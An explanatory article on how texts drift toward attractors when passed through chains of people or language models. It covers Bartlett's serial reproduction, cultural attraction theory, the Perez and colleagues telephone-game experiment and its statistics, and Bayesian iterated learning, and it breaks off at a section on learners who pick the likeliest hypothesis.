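# Drift toward attractors in transmission chains of language models

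## Transmission chains and where the idea came from

A transmission chain is a series of agents in which each receives only the previous agent's text, does a task with it and passes on the result. Psychologists have run such chains with people for about a century, mostly to learn how stories and beliefs change as they spread. Researchers now run them with language models too, because models increasingly work on text that other models wrote. They mainly study drift, which is any cumulative change in a text along the chain. Drift may be random, or it may have a direction, so that chains with very different starting texts end with similar tone, style or claims. An attractor is a text, or a value of some property of texts, that chains approach from many starting points.

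Suppose the starting text reads: "A fire in the flour store closed the Mill Street bakery on Tuesday. Two workers breathed in smoke and went to hospital." A researcher asks a language model to rephrase it "without modifying its meaning", the instruction Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) used in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. The model might write: "A fire at a Mill Street bakery on Tuesday left two workers in hospital, and the shop has closed for now." A fresh copy of the model, with no record of the original, gets that sentence and the same instruction, and might write: "A local bakery has closed temporarily after a fire. Two employees are recovering in hospital." Each version is a passable paraphrase of the one before it. Yet after two rewrites, the flour store, the street and the day are gone, and the text includes two claims absent from the original, that the closure is temporary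 and that the workers are recovering. The next model receives only the latest version, so it cannot detect these changes.

### Bartlett's serial reproduction

The design goes back to Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist who called it serial reproduction and described his results in *Remembering* (1932). The leading memory experiments of the time were by Hermann Ebbinghaus, who drilled himself on lists of nonsense syllables such as SEH and RUP and timed how long he took to learn them. Wagoner (2015) recounts Bartlett's objections in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*. Bartlett argued that no experimenter can fully remove meaning from material a person has to respond to, and that trying to do so discards most of what matters in ordinary remembering, including people's past experience and interests. He drew instead on the work of the French psychologist Jean Philippe, who in 1897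 had asked people to handle a small object with their eyes closed, draw it, and draw it again at intervals of a month or two. Some details disappeared from the drawings, others grew until they dominated, and the object looked more and more like a generic example of its type.

Bartlett applied the same idea to stories, testing both individuals and chains of people. In a chain, the first person read a story and wrote it down from memory, then the second read only that written version and did the same. Bartlett later credited this arrangement to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had suggested using "Russian Scandal", a parlour game now better known as telephone.

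His most famous material was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale. Two young men go to a river to hunt seals, and a war party in a canoe invites them along. One declines, saying his relatives do not know where he has gone. The other joins the fighting upriver. He hears a warrior say he has been hit, but he feels nothing and concludes that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells his story. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

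This tale became more conventional even when one person retold it from memory. In a version written after 20 hours, which DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* page reprints from Bartlett's book, the arrows lie in a "boat", the young man who stays behind refuses "on the ground of family ties", and the ghosts are the enemy. The tale changed more when it passed through a chain of people. By the tenth version in one chain, the two men were fishing for seals in a "Bay of Manpapan", which is not in the original. Bartlett concluded, in a passage quoted by the podcast *From the Vault*, that incidents change places, opinions turn into their opposites, and "names and numbers rarely survive intact for more than a few reproductions".

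Textbooks have concluded from this that memory is always unreliable. Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) that neither Bartlett's experiments nor his theory supports that conclusion. Bartlett held that people fit what they read into schemas, which are organised bodies of past experience. On this account, strange material changes until it fits, while material that already fits should change little. He picked a tale from an unfamiliar culture because he expected it to change a great deal. He also expected the changes to stop. He wrote that the end product of a chain "approaches stability" as it settles into the conventions of the group, which is close to the notion of an attractor. His evidence for the schema account was mixed, because a newspaper report of a cricket match also came out full of errors when it was passed along a chain of men who knew the game well.

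A later experiment, *The serial reproduction of an urban myth* (2022), tested the account more carefully. Eighty students formed 16 chains of five. Each student read two stories once, "The War of the Ghosts" and an American urban legend about a vanishing hitchhiker, and then wrote them out from memory. Half the chains wrote as if giving a statement to a police officer, and the other half as if telling a friend. Averaged over the five positions, the students kept about 24% of the details of the legend and 21% of those of the folk tale. This difference was small but reliable, and consistent with Bartlett's account, though the broad themes of the two stories survived about equally well. The imagined audience made a larger difference. Students kept 25% of the details when writing for the police officer and 20% when writing for the friend, although the gap had closed by the fourth student in the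 chain.

The experimenters thought the folk tale might decay faster because it needed more adapting. Both stories decayed at a similar rate, and the experimenters came to doubt that serial reproduction is a good model of how culture passes between people. The amount of detail stopped falling significantly after the third student. An attractor would produce this levelling-off, but so would a story running out of forgettable details, and five steps are too few to tell the two apart.

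Psychologists kept the method despite these doubts because it makes slight tendencies visible. A habit of softening or shortening that nobody would notice in one retelling may be plain after ten. Dallinger, a software package for behavioural research, includes a ready-made version of the experiment. Its description, *Bartlett (1932), stories*, says Bartlett's methods are valuable because they expose the cumulative effects of the forces that reshape memories.

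### Stability without faithful copying

Bartlett found that retelling alters stories a great deal, yet folktales and recipes stay recognisable for generations. According to one family of theories, modelled on Darwinian evolution, this is because people mostly copy faithfully, and the variants they prefer to adopt spread at the expense of others. In 1996 the anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed a different explanation, which became cultural attraction theory. He argued that a story can change each time it is retold and still remain stable in the population, provided the changes tend in the same direction. Tellers who stray from the usual version of a folktale tend to drift back towards it, because their memories and interests resemble those of everyone else. *Cultural Attractors* (Claidière and Sperber, 2024) uses this example to contrast the two explanations. On the Darwinian account, a teller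 who has heard several versions picks the most memorable one and copies it. On Claidière and Sperber's account, the teller builds a new version, and memory pushes it towards the memorable form. They accept that both processes happen and that the dispute is over how much each contributes.

The philosopher Andrew Buskell sharpened the contrast. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, calls an account preservative if it treats change as error in a copying process, and transformative if it treats change as a product of the way people reconstruct what they take in. He also found that writers on the subject had used "attractor" in four senses without noticing. It could mean:

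- a patterned tendency in how individuals transform what they receive;
- a point around which variants cluster;
- a variant that becomes more common over time;
- an equilibrium at which a population settles.

These four senses do not always identify the same attractors, as Buskell shows with a model that Claidière and Sperber published in 2007. Each person in an imaginary population smokes between 0 and 30 cigarettes a day. Newcomers choose an older smoker to learn from and then settle on a number of their own, with a pull towards either 5 or 25. If they choose whom to learn from at random, the population gathers around 5 and 25, and all four senses identify those numbers as attractors. If they strongly prefer to learn from people who smoke 10 a day, the population gathers around 10, although nothing in the way anyone learns pulls towards that number.

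A simple transmission chain removes this complication. Each agent receives exactly one text and cannot choose whom to learn from, so texts are transformed without any selection between rival versions. This makes chains well suited to studying attraction, but limits what they can show about groups whose members decide which of several messages to pass on. Even in a chain, a patterned tendency need not produce a cluster because, as Buskell notes, the versions may never gather anywhere if reconstructions jump far enough from one version to the next.

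Sperber also said that an attractor is a statistical pattern that explains nothing by itself, and that "it does not physically 'attract' anything". The explanation lies in the causes that bias each small transformation, which researchers in this tradition call factors of attraction. Buskell sorts these into the way people reconstruct what they learn, their motives for using or passing on a variant, and their surroundings. China's Qing dynasty gave people a motive to adopt the Manchu haircut by making it compulsory on pain of death. Surroundings matter too, since a region without clay will not develop clay tablets, whatever its inhabitants find easy to remember. Similarly, reporting that chains of language models end in cheerful prose describes a pattern but leaves open whether the cause lies in the model's training, the instruction or the starting texts.

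The best-known attempt to observe attraction in the laboratory concerns bloodletting, which was one of the main medical treatments in the West for centuries. In *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015) considered whether the practice spread because it worked, because prestigious physicians endorsed it, or because people find the idea naturally appealing. Anthropological records showed that many unrelated cultures let blood, for different complaints and by different methods. Neither medical effectiveness nor the prestige of Western doctors could fully explain this. They then ran three transmission-chain experiments in the United States, where bloodletting is no longer part of the culture. Stories in which someone let blood as a cure survived longer in the chains than stories about some other common therapies, and the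 versions that survived best were also the most common around the world. In the last experiment, the starting story described an accidental cut, and it could turn into a story about bloodletting as it was passed on.

That last result matters most for the theory because participants added new content when they turned a cut into a cure. A Darwinian could explain a story outlasting its rivals by saying that it may be easier to remember, but that wouldn't explain the added content. The experiment is weaker as evidence that the tendency is universal, since Americans may well have come across bloodletting in history lessons or films.

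In Bartlett's experiments, the story changed as people rewrote it from memory. A language model has the whole text in its input while it rewrites, so forgetting in the human sense plays no part. Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn (2018) came closer to this situation in *Faking the News*, where they ran human chains that did not depend on recall. They distinguished random copying error from non-random guided variation, and found that the changes people made on purpose still reflected familiar cognitive biases, so directed change does not require forgetting.

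### Chains, conversations and retraining

Language models can build on one another's output in several ways, and a finding about one does not carry over to the rest. In a transmission chain, each step uses only the latest text. If *M* is the model, *p* the instruction and *x*ₙ the text after *n* steps, then

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *M*(*p*, *x*ₙ).

Anything a step leaves out is lost unless a later model happens to restore it. Perez and colleagues describe their chains with an equation of this form.

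In a conversation, two or more models take turns and the history stays in the input:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *M*(*p*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).

In a conversation, a model can reread the opening message and correct later mistakes, as long as the exchange fits in its context window. But its input also includes all the earlier turns, including its own, and it may continue their pattern. When all the speakers are instances of one model, researchers call the exchange self-play. Many working systems fall between a conversation and a chain, for instance when an agent receives another agent's summary of a file but can also open the file itself.

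In retraining, developers train a new model on text that an older one produced, then train another on the new model's output, and so on. This changes the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds to any input. Earlier studies, which Perez and colleagues review, found that a series of models trained this way sometimes collapses towards the most likely outputs while rarer ones disappear. The collapse affects everything the new model writes. Drift in a transmission chain affects only the text passed along it, because the model's weights stay the same. After fifty steps, the model responds to any given text exactly as it would have at the first step.

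That holds because the chains use a frozen model, whose weights don't change during the experiment. Experimenters usually also fix the prompt, the instruction that accompanies each text. When both are fixed, every step applies the same rule to a new input. In Bartlett's chains of people, by contrast, each participant brought their own habits to the story.

The remaining setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word and drawing one. Suppose it gives "closed" a probability of 60% and "shut" 40%. At a temperature of 1, it draws with those probabilities. At 0.5 they become about 69% and 31%, and at 2 about 55% and 45%. At 0 the model always picks "closed", so chains with the same starting text follow the same path, apart from small irregularities in computing. At any higher setting, two chains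 with the same starting text can diverge within a few steps, so an experimenter has to run several to distinguish a tendency of the model from chance.

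## What an attractor is and how it is measured

Perez and colleagues define an attractor as an equilibrium point of repeated rewriting, meaning a value that further rewriting would not change. This is close to Buskell's sense of an equilibrium at which a population settles. It also avoids having to decide whether a language model has priors in the way a person does, which Bayesian accounts of convergence require. Perez and colleagues developed a way to estimate both an attractor's position, which is where chains are heading, and its strength, which is how much of a text's initial distance from that position disappears over a given number of steps.

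The experimenters gave each text four scores and looked for an attractor in each score separately, because a whole text can't be placed on a number line. An attractor of this kind could be a particular level of positivity, which two texts can share while having nothing else in common.

### The telephone-game experiment

The experiment used six models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, Meta's Llama 3 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. All six date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the method is of more lasting interest than the exact numbers.

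Every agent in a chain received the same instruction, which was one of three:

- **Rephrase:** reword the text without changing its meaning.
- **Take inspiration:** "create a new original text by taking inspiration from this text".
- **Continue:** carry on from where the text stops.

All three instructions told the model to output only its new text, so under Continue, the next agent normally saw the continuation without the passage it continued.

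Perez and colleagues started the chains from 20 texts written by people: five scientific abstracts, ten news articles and five social media comments. To cover the range of each score, they picked abstracts at five evenly spaced levels of difficulty, comments at five levels of toxicity, and news articles at five levels of positivity and five of length. For each combination of model, task and starting text, they ran five chains of 50 steps with different random seeds at a temperature of 0.8, which produced 1,800 chains and 90,000 generated texts. Software scored each text on these four properties.

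| Property | How the software scores it | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments labelled by people, estimates the probability that the text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable | 0 to 1 |
| Positivity | VADER, a tool designed for social media posts, combines ratings of individual words with a set of rules | −1 to 1 |
| Difficulty | The Gunning fog index combines average sentence length with the percentage of long words | Roughly the years of schooling a reader needs |
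| Length | A count of characters | No upper limit |

One starting text was an angry comment in which a Vietnam veteran calls the recipient an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After 50 steps with the instruction Continue, a GPT-3.5 chain had arrived at a eulogy for a dead friend, full of laughter, light and gratitude. A chain with the instruction Take inspiration ended in an essay on building authentic relationships. In the final text of the Rephrase chain, the writer still ends a friendship over an accusation of dishonesty and some remarks about Vietnam, but in the tone of a formal letter and without the name-calling.

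### From a fitted line to position and strength

Take one model, one task and one property, such as positivity. The experiment supplies 100 chains, and each chain gives a pair of numbers: the score of the starting text, *x*₀, and the score after 50 steps, *x*₅₀. Perez and colleagues plotted these pairs and fitted a straight line through them:

*x*₅₀ = *I* + *s* *x*₀.

The slope *s* is the share of an initial difference in scores that remains at the end. With a slope of 1, two texts that start 0.4 apart end 0.4 apart on average. With a slope of 0, the starting score does not help predict the final one. The intercept *I* is the predicted final score of a text that starts at 0.

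Now suppose that the last text of each chain becomes the first text of another chain of the same kind. If the same line still applies, then *x*₁₀₀ = *I* + *s* *x*₅₀, and so on for as many chains as one likes. An equilibrium is a score *L* that this rule leaves unchanged, so that

*L* = *I* + *s* *L*, and therefore *L* = *I* / (1 − *s*).

Subtracting the equation for *L* from the equation for *x*₅₀ gives the distance from equilibrium:

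*x*₅₀ − *L* = *s* (*x*₀ − *L*).

Each run of 50 steps multiplies the distance by *s*, so after *k* runs the distance is *s*ᵏ times the original. If |*s*| is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero and every starting score leads to the attractor at *L* = *I*/(1 − *s*). The attractor's strength is 1 − |*s*|. A strength of 0 means no attraction, and a strength of 1 means that the score after one chain does not depend on the starting score. If *s* is 1 or more, differences persist or grow, and the line implies no attractor. A negative slope would mean that texts cross to the other side of the equilibrium.

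Suppose the fitted line for positivity has *I* = 0.45 and *s* = 0.10. The attractor's position is 0.45/0.90 = 0.5, and its strength is 0.9. A cheerful text that starts at 0.9 should end at 0.45 + 0.09 = 0.54, and a gloomy one that starts at −0.5 should end at 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. The gap between them shrinks from 1.4 to 0.14. Another 50 steps would bring them to about 0.50 and 0.49.

A strength of 0.9 may be the result of many small steps. If each step closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, that fraction is only about 4.5%, because 0.1 to the power 1/50 is about 0.955. The first step would take the cheerful text from 0.9 to about 0.88, a change that a reader would hardly notice and that the randomness of a single rewrite could easily hide. Half of the gap would be gone after 15 steps.

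Strength depends on the length of the chain. This imaginary model has a strength of 0.9 over 50 steps but about 0.37 over ten. Two experiments with chains of different lengths can therefore give different strengths for models that behave identically. The position does not depend on chain length, at least while the pull stays even.

### What the chains did

Before fitting any lines, Perez and colleagues checked whether the later steps of a chain changed the texts beyond what the first step did. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the scores of the 100 texts written at the first step with the scores at each later step. This test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and gives the probability of a gap at least that large if both samples came from the same source. For most combinations of model, task and property, that probability fell steadily as the chains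 went on, more often in the Take inspiration and Continue tasks than in Rephrase. For example, the difficulty of a text hardly changed after one rewrite but changed greatly over a chain. The general trend is clear, although the 100 scores are not fully independent because five of them come from each starting text.

Comparing models on single outputs can give the wrong ranking for longer chains. When a Mistral and a Llama model were each run in chains from the same starting text, the model whose output was less toxic after one step was more toxic by the ninth. This is only an illustration, because it rests on the average of five chains from a single text. Across all the texts, the toxicity attractors of the six models did not differ significantly in position, and all of them were close to zero.

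The distribution of toxicity quickly narrowed to a peak around zero. Positivity stayed close to its original distribution under Rephrase and changed more under the other tasks. Texts became shorter on average in chains of GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama, and longer in chains of Mixtral and GPT-4o mini.

The fitted slope implied an attractor in all 72 combinations of model, task and property, but the strength of attraction varied considerably with the instruction. Continue produced stronger attraction than Rephrase, by 0.22 to 0.42 on the 0-to-1 scale (a 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under the statistical model). Take inspiration was in between, exceeding Rephrase by 0.04 to 0.24.

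Continue differs from Rephrase in more than the freedom it gives. An agent that never sees the original passage can hardly preserve its tone, so a low slope is partly built into the task. A further experiment with the smaller Llama model avoided this problem by keeping the Take inspiration instruction and varying how much the model should change the text, from "very minor" through "moderate" to "radical". Attraction became stronger as the permitted change grew, for every property except length. Perez and colleagues suggest that length is an exception because a "minor" change refers to meaning and so does not restrict how long a text may be. Since the prompts were otherwise identical, this experiment is better evidence that looser instructions strengthen attraction than the comparison between tasks is.

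Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties. They were stronger than those of positivity and difficulty by about 0.13 to 0.36, and than those of length by 0.24 to 0.47. Positivity, difficulty and length did not differ significantly from one another.

The differences between models are harder to interpret. GPT-4o mini and the larger Llama showed weaker attraction than GPT-3.5, the smaller Llama and Mixtral. Of the two Mistral AI models, the larger showed slightly stronger attraction, but the difference was not significant. Six models from three companies are too few to tell whether more capable models keep closer to the text they receive, because the effect of size can't be separated from that of the models' other differences.

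The attractors' positions also varied by task and model. Positivity settled at a higher level under Take inspiration and Continue than under Rephrase, which is consistent with the eulogy and the essay on relationships. It settled lower for the smaller Llama than for the two OpenAI and two Mistral AI models.

In chains of the smaller Llama model, raising the temperature strengthened attraction under the more constrained instructions, Rephrase and Take inspiration, but not under Continue. The experimenters suggest that randomness weakens the constraints a strict instruction imposes, and that Continue imposes few to begin with.

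They also compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with models that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Fine-tuning moved the attractors toward shorter, harder texts but barely changed their positions for toxicity and positivity. Perez and colleagues infer from this that the base models were already fairly close to human preferences on those two properties, perhaps because developers had filtered the training data. Fine-tuning also strengthened the pull of the toxicity attractor and weakened that of the difficulty attractor. They suggest this is because people agree about rudeness, so fine-tuning pushes consistently in one direction, but disagree about how difficult a text should be.

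Most of the chains used a single model throughout. In a smaller test that mixed Mistral 7B and the smaller Llama, the attractor often, but not always, fell between those of the two models on their own. Averaging the individual models' attractors therefore does not reliably predict where a mixed chain will end.

Some chains changed abruptly. In one run of Mistral 7B under Continue, a text about making xiangqi, or Chinese chess, accessible to disabled players contained 12 hashtags at the 13th step and 283 at the 14th. By the 45th step it consisted almost entirely of hashtags with short descriptions. In chains like this, the length rose sharply at some steps and later returned to its earlier level. Perez and colleagues removed the hashtags before the main analysis because a few such texts would have distorted the averages. This is sensible for estimating typical behaviour, but the fitted lines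 therefore leave out the most abrupt changes in the data.

### Weaknesses of the fitted line

A slope below 1, which all 72 combinations had, is weak evidence of an attractor, because random scoring error can push the slope below 1 even when nothing is pulling the texts anywhere. For example, a model might preserve tone perfectly while changing the words. The scoring software makes errors that depend on the exact wording, so a text that scored too high at the start will usually score nearer its true value once the model has reworded it. If such errors account for a fifth of the variation in starting scores, the slope comes out at 0.8, and the formulas give an attractor of strength 0.2 at the average score of whichever starting texts the experimenter chose. Choosing starting texts for their extreme scores, as this experiment did, makes the problem worse.

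Scoring error cannot explain slopes close to zero. Such slopes show that the final score barely depends on the starting score, but not that the final scores gather around a particular value. If the last text of every chain were drawn at random from a library, the slope would be about 0 and the strength about 1, even though the final texts would be scattered over the whole scale. The temperature result may therefore have another explanation, since extra randomness could lower the slope by erasing the influence of the starting score without pulling texts towards any point. The spread of the final scores distinguishes these cases. For toxicity the spread is very narrow, so the texts clearly did gather.

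Even so, the evidence for the toxicity result is thin. Only five of the 20 starting texts came from the set chosen to vary in toxicity. The others were scientific abstracts and news articles, which seldom contain insults, so the slope must depend heavily on a few angry comments. Zero is also the lowest possible score, so chains could approach it only from above. The experiment therefore could not show texts moving towards the attractor from both sides, as they would if it were in the middle of the scale.

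Fitting a straight line also assumes a single destination. In chains of both Llama models, final positivity scores had two peaks, one positive and one negative. Suppose that starting scores are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and that chains starting above zero end at 0.5 while those starting below zero end at −0.5. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.75 and an intercept of 0, which gives a weak attractor at 0, although no chain ends there. If each chain were equally likely to end at either peak, whatever its starting score, the slope would be 0 and the formulas would give a full-strength attractor, again at 0. The low attractor position for positivity in the smaller Llama may therefore mean that more of its chains ended in the negative group, rather than that its chains all moved toward one lower score.

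Estimates of position become unstable when attraction is weak. A fitted line always passes through the average starting score and the average final score, so the position can also be written as

*L* = average start + (average final − average start) / (1 − *s*).

If the average moves from 0.20 to 0.25 and the slope is 0.90, the position is 0.7. If the slope is 0.95, the position is 1.2, which is above the maximum of the positivity scale. A small error in the slope has a large effect because the formula divides by a number close to zero. Rephrase had the weakest attraction, so its positions are the least reliable.

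Comparisons of attractor position between models are also uninformative for difficulty and length. None of the differences was significant, but the credible intervals were all about 5.5 units wide. The analysis would give almost exactly the same width with no data if each parameter had the standard normal prior that Perez and colleagues specify for their analysis of strength. The result is therefore not evidence that the models share an attractor for length, especially as some visibly lengthened texts while others shortened them.

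Finally, the scores are crude. VADER was built for social media posts, but here it also rated scientific abstracts. The fog index rises with long words and long sentences, whether or not the ideas are hard. A chain can lose every fact in a text while all four scores stay the same, and no score would show that the two claims added to the bakery report were false. Perez and colleagues published the texts on a website where anyone can follow a chain step by step, so readers can check a surprising score against the text.

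They also repeated the experiment on the smaller Llama with 100 starting texts instead of 20, and found similar strengths and positions, with one exception among 24 values. Five rewordings of each instruction also gave similar strengths and positions, so the results are unlikely to depend on a quirk of one prompt. Neither check addresses scoring error, because the larger set of texts came from the same selection procedure and the software did not change.

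In the most demanding check, Perez and colleagues fitted the line using only the first ten steps of each chain, calculated the attractors, and compared them with the scores after 50 steps. The distributions had moved toward the predicted positions and were narrower where the predicted strength was greater. This partly answers the objection about randomness, since scattered final texts would not have produced narrow distributions. It also supports the assumption that later steps follow much the same rule as earlier ones. But they judged the match by eye and gave no figure for how far the predictions missed, and one predicted position fell outside the range of the plot. They acknowledge that finding a fixed point this way does not prove that an attractor exists.

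### Other ways to detect convergence

One can measure convergence without fitting a line. Perez and colleagues compared pairs of chains and found that the two final texts often resembled each other more than the two starting texts had. This comparison uses the whole text rather than a single score, but it reveals little about what the texts have come to share.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, measured how much the spread in assertiveness between texts shrank. They wrote ten short texts that conveyed the same facts about artificial sweeteners and weight control, but the most cautious called its claim "speculative" and the most assertive called it a "mathematical fact". Each text went through 100 separate chains of 100 steps. At every step, Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, had to share the important parts with the next agent. The researchers scored assertiveness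 from 0 to 10 at every tenth step.

The starting texts ranged from 2.4 to 7.2, a spread of 4.8 points. After 100 steps, the averages for the ten texts were all around 4.4, within 0.60 points of one another. The four most cautious texts had become more assertive by 0.51 to 1.78 points, and the five most assertive had become less so by 1.29 to 2.60 points. A general shift towards caution or confidence would have moved all the texts the same way, so movement from both sides is good evidence that they were converging on a point in between. This experiment also avoids the earlier one's mixture of abstracts, news and insults, because its texts differed only in tone.

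We can check from the published figures whether the individual chains converged or only their averages did. Ghafouri and Ferrara divided the texts into a more cautious half and a more assertive half. The gap between the halves shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, which was 0.45 times the standard deviation within the halves. That standard deviation was therefore about 0.56 points, so most chains ended close to 4.4. The final gap was about 8% of the original, which corresponds to a slope of 0.08 and a strength of 0.92 over 100 steps. Evidently a newer model can also show strong attraction, at least for this topic and with an instruction that invites selection.

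Other researchers track when a text stops changing. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) examined models that repeatedly revised scientific abstracts, using measures such as edit distance, the number of edits needed to turn one text into another. The changes shrank quickly, then levelled off at small variations in wording. At a temperature of 0, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unaltered, after 2.6 revisions on average. If rewriting in general follows this pattern, the constant pull of 4.5% per step in the worked example is only an average, and most of the movement comes early.

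A text that no longer changes is a fixed point, but not necessarily an attractor. If a model copied its input perfectly, every starting text would be a fixed point, and no two chains would get closer together. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chains at a temperature of 0 typically enter either a fixed point or a short cycle. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such cycles under repeated paraphrase.

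Some experiments avoid relying on a single score by converting each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) followed a sentence through repeated rewriting that was meant to preserve its meaning. The rewritten versions' similarity to the original settled near 0.75, and the later versions' embeddings clustered in a small region. This shows that the sentence stopped drifting, but to show attraction in the sense used here, quite different starting sentences would also have to end up in the same region.

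A stable cluster might form without a real attractor, either by chance in the sampling or because of the wording of the prompt template. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) proposes inserting different text into the loop and observing whether the chain returns to its earlier region or moves away for good. Repeating this with larger and larger disturbances gives an estimate of how far a text can move and still return, which neither a slope nor a shrinking spread can provide.

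## Why repetition can bring out a weak tendency

A fitted line measures how fast texts approach an attractor, but it does not explain why a chain has one. The best-developed explanation comes from research on how languages change. Everyone learns a language from people who learned it in the same way, so whatever learners find easy or natural can shape the language again in each generation. In 2001 the linguist Simon Kirby turned this idea into a computer model. The first learner sees some utterances, forms a hypothesis about the language and produces new utterances. The next learner sees only those new utterances. Researchers call this process iterated learning.

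It has the structure of a transmission chain, and its main prediction now appears in work on AI agents. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) summarises the theory's prediction that a chain gradually loses the original evidence and keeps what its members already expected.

### Learners who sample from their beliefs

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends if every learner follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. A learner starts with a prior, *P*(*h*), which is the probability it gives to hypothesis *h* before it sees any data. It also knows the likelihood, *P*(*d* | *h*), which is the probability that someone who holds *h* would produce the data *d*. After seeing *d*, it gives *h* the posterior probability

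*P*(*h* | *d*) = *P*(*d* | *h*) *P*(*h*) / *P*(*d*),

where *P*(*d*) is the average of *P*(*d* | *h*) over all hypotheses, weighted by their priors.

The learner still has to choose one hypothesis before it can produce its own data. Griffiths and Kalish first considered learners who sample, meaning they choose a hypothesis with a posterior of 70% on 70% of occasions. People often choose this way in experiments, a habit psychologists call probability matching. As a chain of samplers grows, the probability that a learner holds *h* approaches the prior *P*(*h*), whatever data the first learner saw.

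The proof has two parts. Suppose first that a learner already holds each hypothesis with its prior probability. It will then produce the data *d* with probability *P*(*d*), by the definition of *P*(*d*). The next learner sees *d* and chooses *h* with probability *P*(*h* | *d*). Summed over all possible data, its probability of choosing *h* is

Σ *P*(*h* | *d*) *P*(*d*) = Σ *P*(*d* | *h*) *P*(*h*) = *P*(*h*) Σ *P*(*d* | *h*) = *P*(*h*).

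The first equality is Bayes' rule with both sides multiplied by *P*(*d*). The last equality holds because the probabilities of everything a learner that holds *h* might produce add up to 1. A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there.

The other part of the argument shows that the chain converges to the prior. Each learner's hypothesis depends on the past only through the previous learner's hypothesis, so the sequence is a Markov chain. By a standard theorem, if a Markov chain has finitely many states, can eventually get from any state to any other, and does not cycle with a fixed period, then it has exactly one stationary distribution (a set of probabilities that another step leaves unchanged) and approaches it from any start. The prior is stationary, so it must be that distribution.

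Informally, the opening data are a single piece of evidence, whereas the prior affects every step. Griffiths and Kalish also noticed that this procedure is a Gibbs sampler, which statisticians already used to draw from distributions too complicated to sample directly. It alternates between drawing a hypothesis given the data and drawing data given the hypothesis. Known results about Gibbs samplers imply that the distance from the prior shrinks geometrically, much as the distance from an attractor does in the fitted-line model.

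This can happen quickly even when there are many hypotheses. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) describes a result by Rafferty and colleagues for a simple model of language evolution. With *n* possible languages and a fixed amount of training per learner, learners in the chain stop learning anything new after on the order of log *n* × log log *n* rounds. Going from a thousand languages to a million multiplies that number by less than three. People behave roughly as the theorem predicts, at least in one task. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) ran chains in which people learned how one quantity depends on another, and the chains converged on relationships that reflected the participants' biases.

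### Two hypotheses and one unreliable message

In the bakery fire example, suppose the agents pass on only whether the closure is temporary or permanent. Before receiving anything, each agent gives "temporary" a probability of 0.6 and "permanent" 0.4. Each settles on an answer and sends one word to the next agent. The word differs from the sender's answer with probability *e*, and all the agents know this error rate. Griffiths and Kalish analysed a slightly more general version of this case.

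When *e* = 0.1, an agent that receives "temporary" gives that answer a posterior probability of 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04), or 93%. An agent that receives "permanent" still gives "temporary" a probability of 0.06/(0.06 + 0.36), or 14%. If the previous agent had settled on "permanent", a sampler therefore switches to "temporary" with probability 0.1 × 0.93 + 0.9 × 0.14, or about 22%. The same calculation gives 15% for the opposite switch. Because switches to "temporary" are more likely, its share grows until equal numbers of chains switch in each direction. This happens when 60% of chains have "temporary" and 40% have "permanent", since 15% of the first group and 22% of the second are each about 9% of all chains.

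For any prior *p*, if *x*ₙ is the probability that the *n*th agent holds "temporary", then

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ + *k* (*p* − *x*ₙ), with *k* = *e*(1 − *e*) / [*m*(1 − *m*)],

where *m* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* is the probability of receiving the word "temporary" from an agent that has only its prior to go on. Each step removes the fraction *k* of the distance from the prior. In the terms of the telephone-game experiment, the attractor's position is *p* and its strength over one step is *k*.

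Samplers end at 60/40 for any error rate strictly between 0 and 1, and the error rate affects only how fast they get there. At *e* = 0.1, the distance to 60/40 halves in about one and a half steps, while at *e* = 0.01 this takes about 17. At exactly 0, no agent ever has reason to change its answer. The same is true at exactly 1, because a word that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right.

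This may explain why looser instructions strengthened attraction in the telephone-game chains. A model told to rephrase a text keeps almost everything its predecessor wrote, which corresponds to a low error rate, while a model told to take inspiration from the text has to fill in more for itself. The analogy is incomplete, however, because positivity in those chains also settled at a higher level under the looser instructions, which a change in the error rate alone would not cause. The instruction presumably also changes what the model is inclined to write.

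The formula also applies to chains whose agents have different priors. With *e* = 0.1, an undecided agent (prior 0.5) moves the probability of "temporary" 36% of the way towards 0.5, while an agent that is 99% sure of "temporary" moves it 93% of the way towards 0.99. If each step uses one of these two kinds of agent at random, the probability ends at about 85%, although the average of the two priors is 74.5%. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reports that Navarro and colleagues also found that the strongest biases tend to dominate in mixed chains.

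### Learners who pick the likeliest hypothesis

Instead of sampling, a learner can always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, which gives it the best chance of recovering its predecessor's hypothesis. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths studied such maximisers in 2007, and switching from sampling to maximising makes a large difference.

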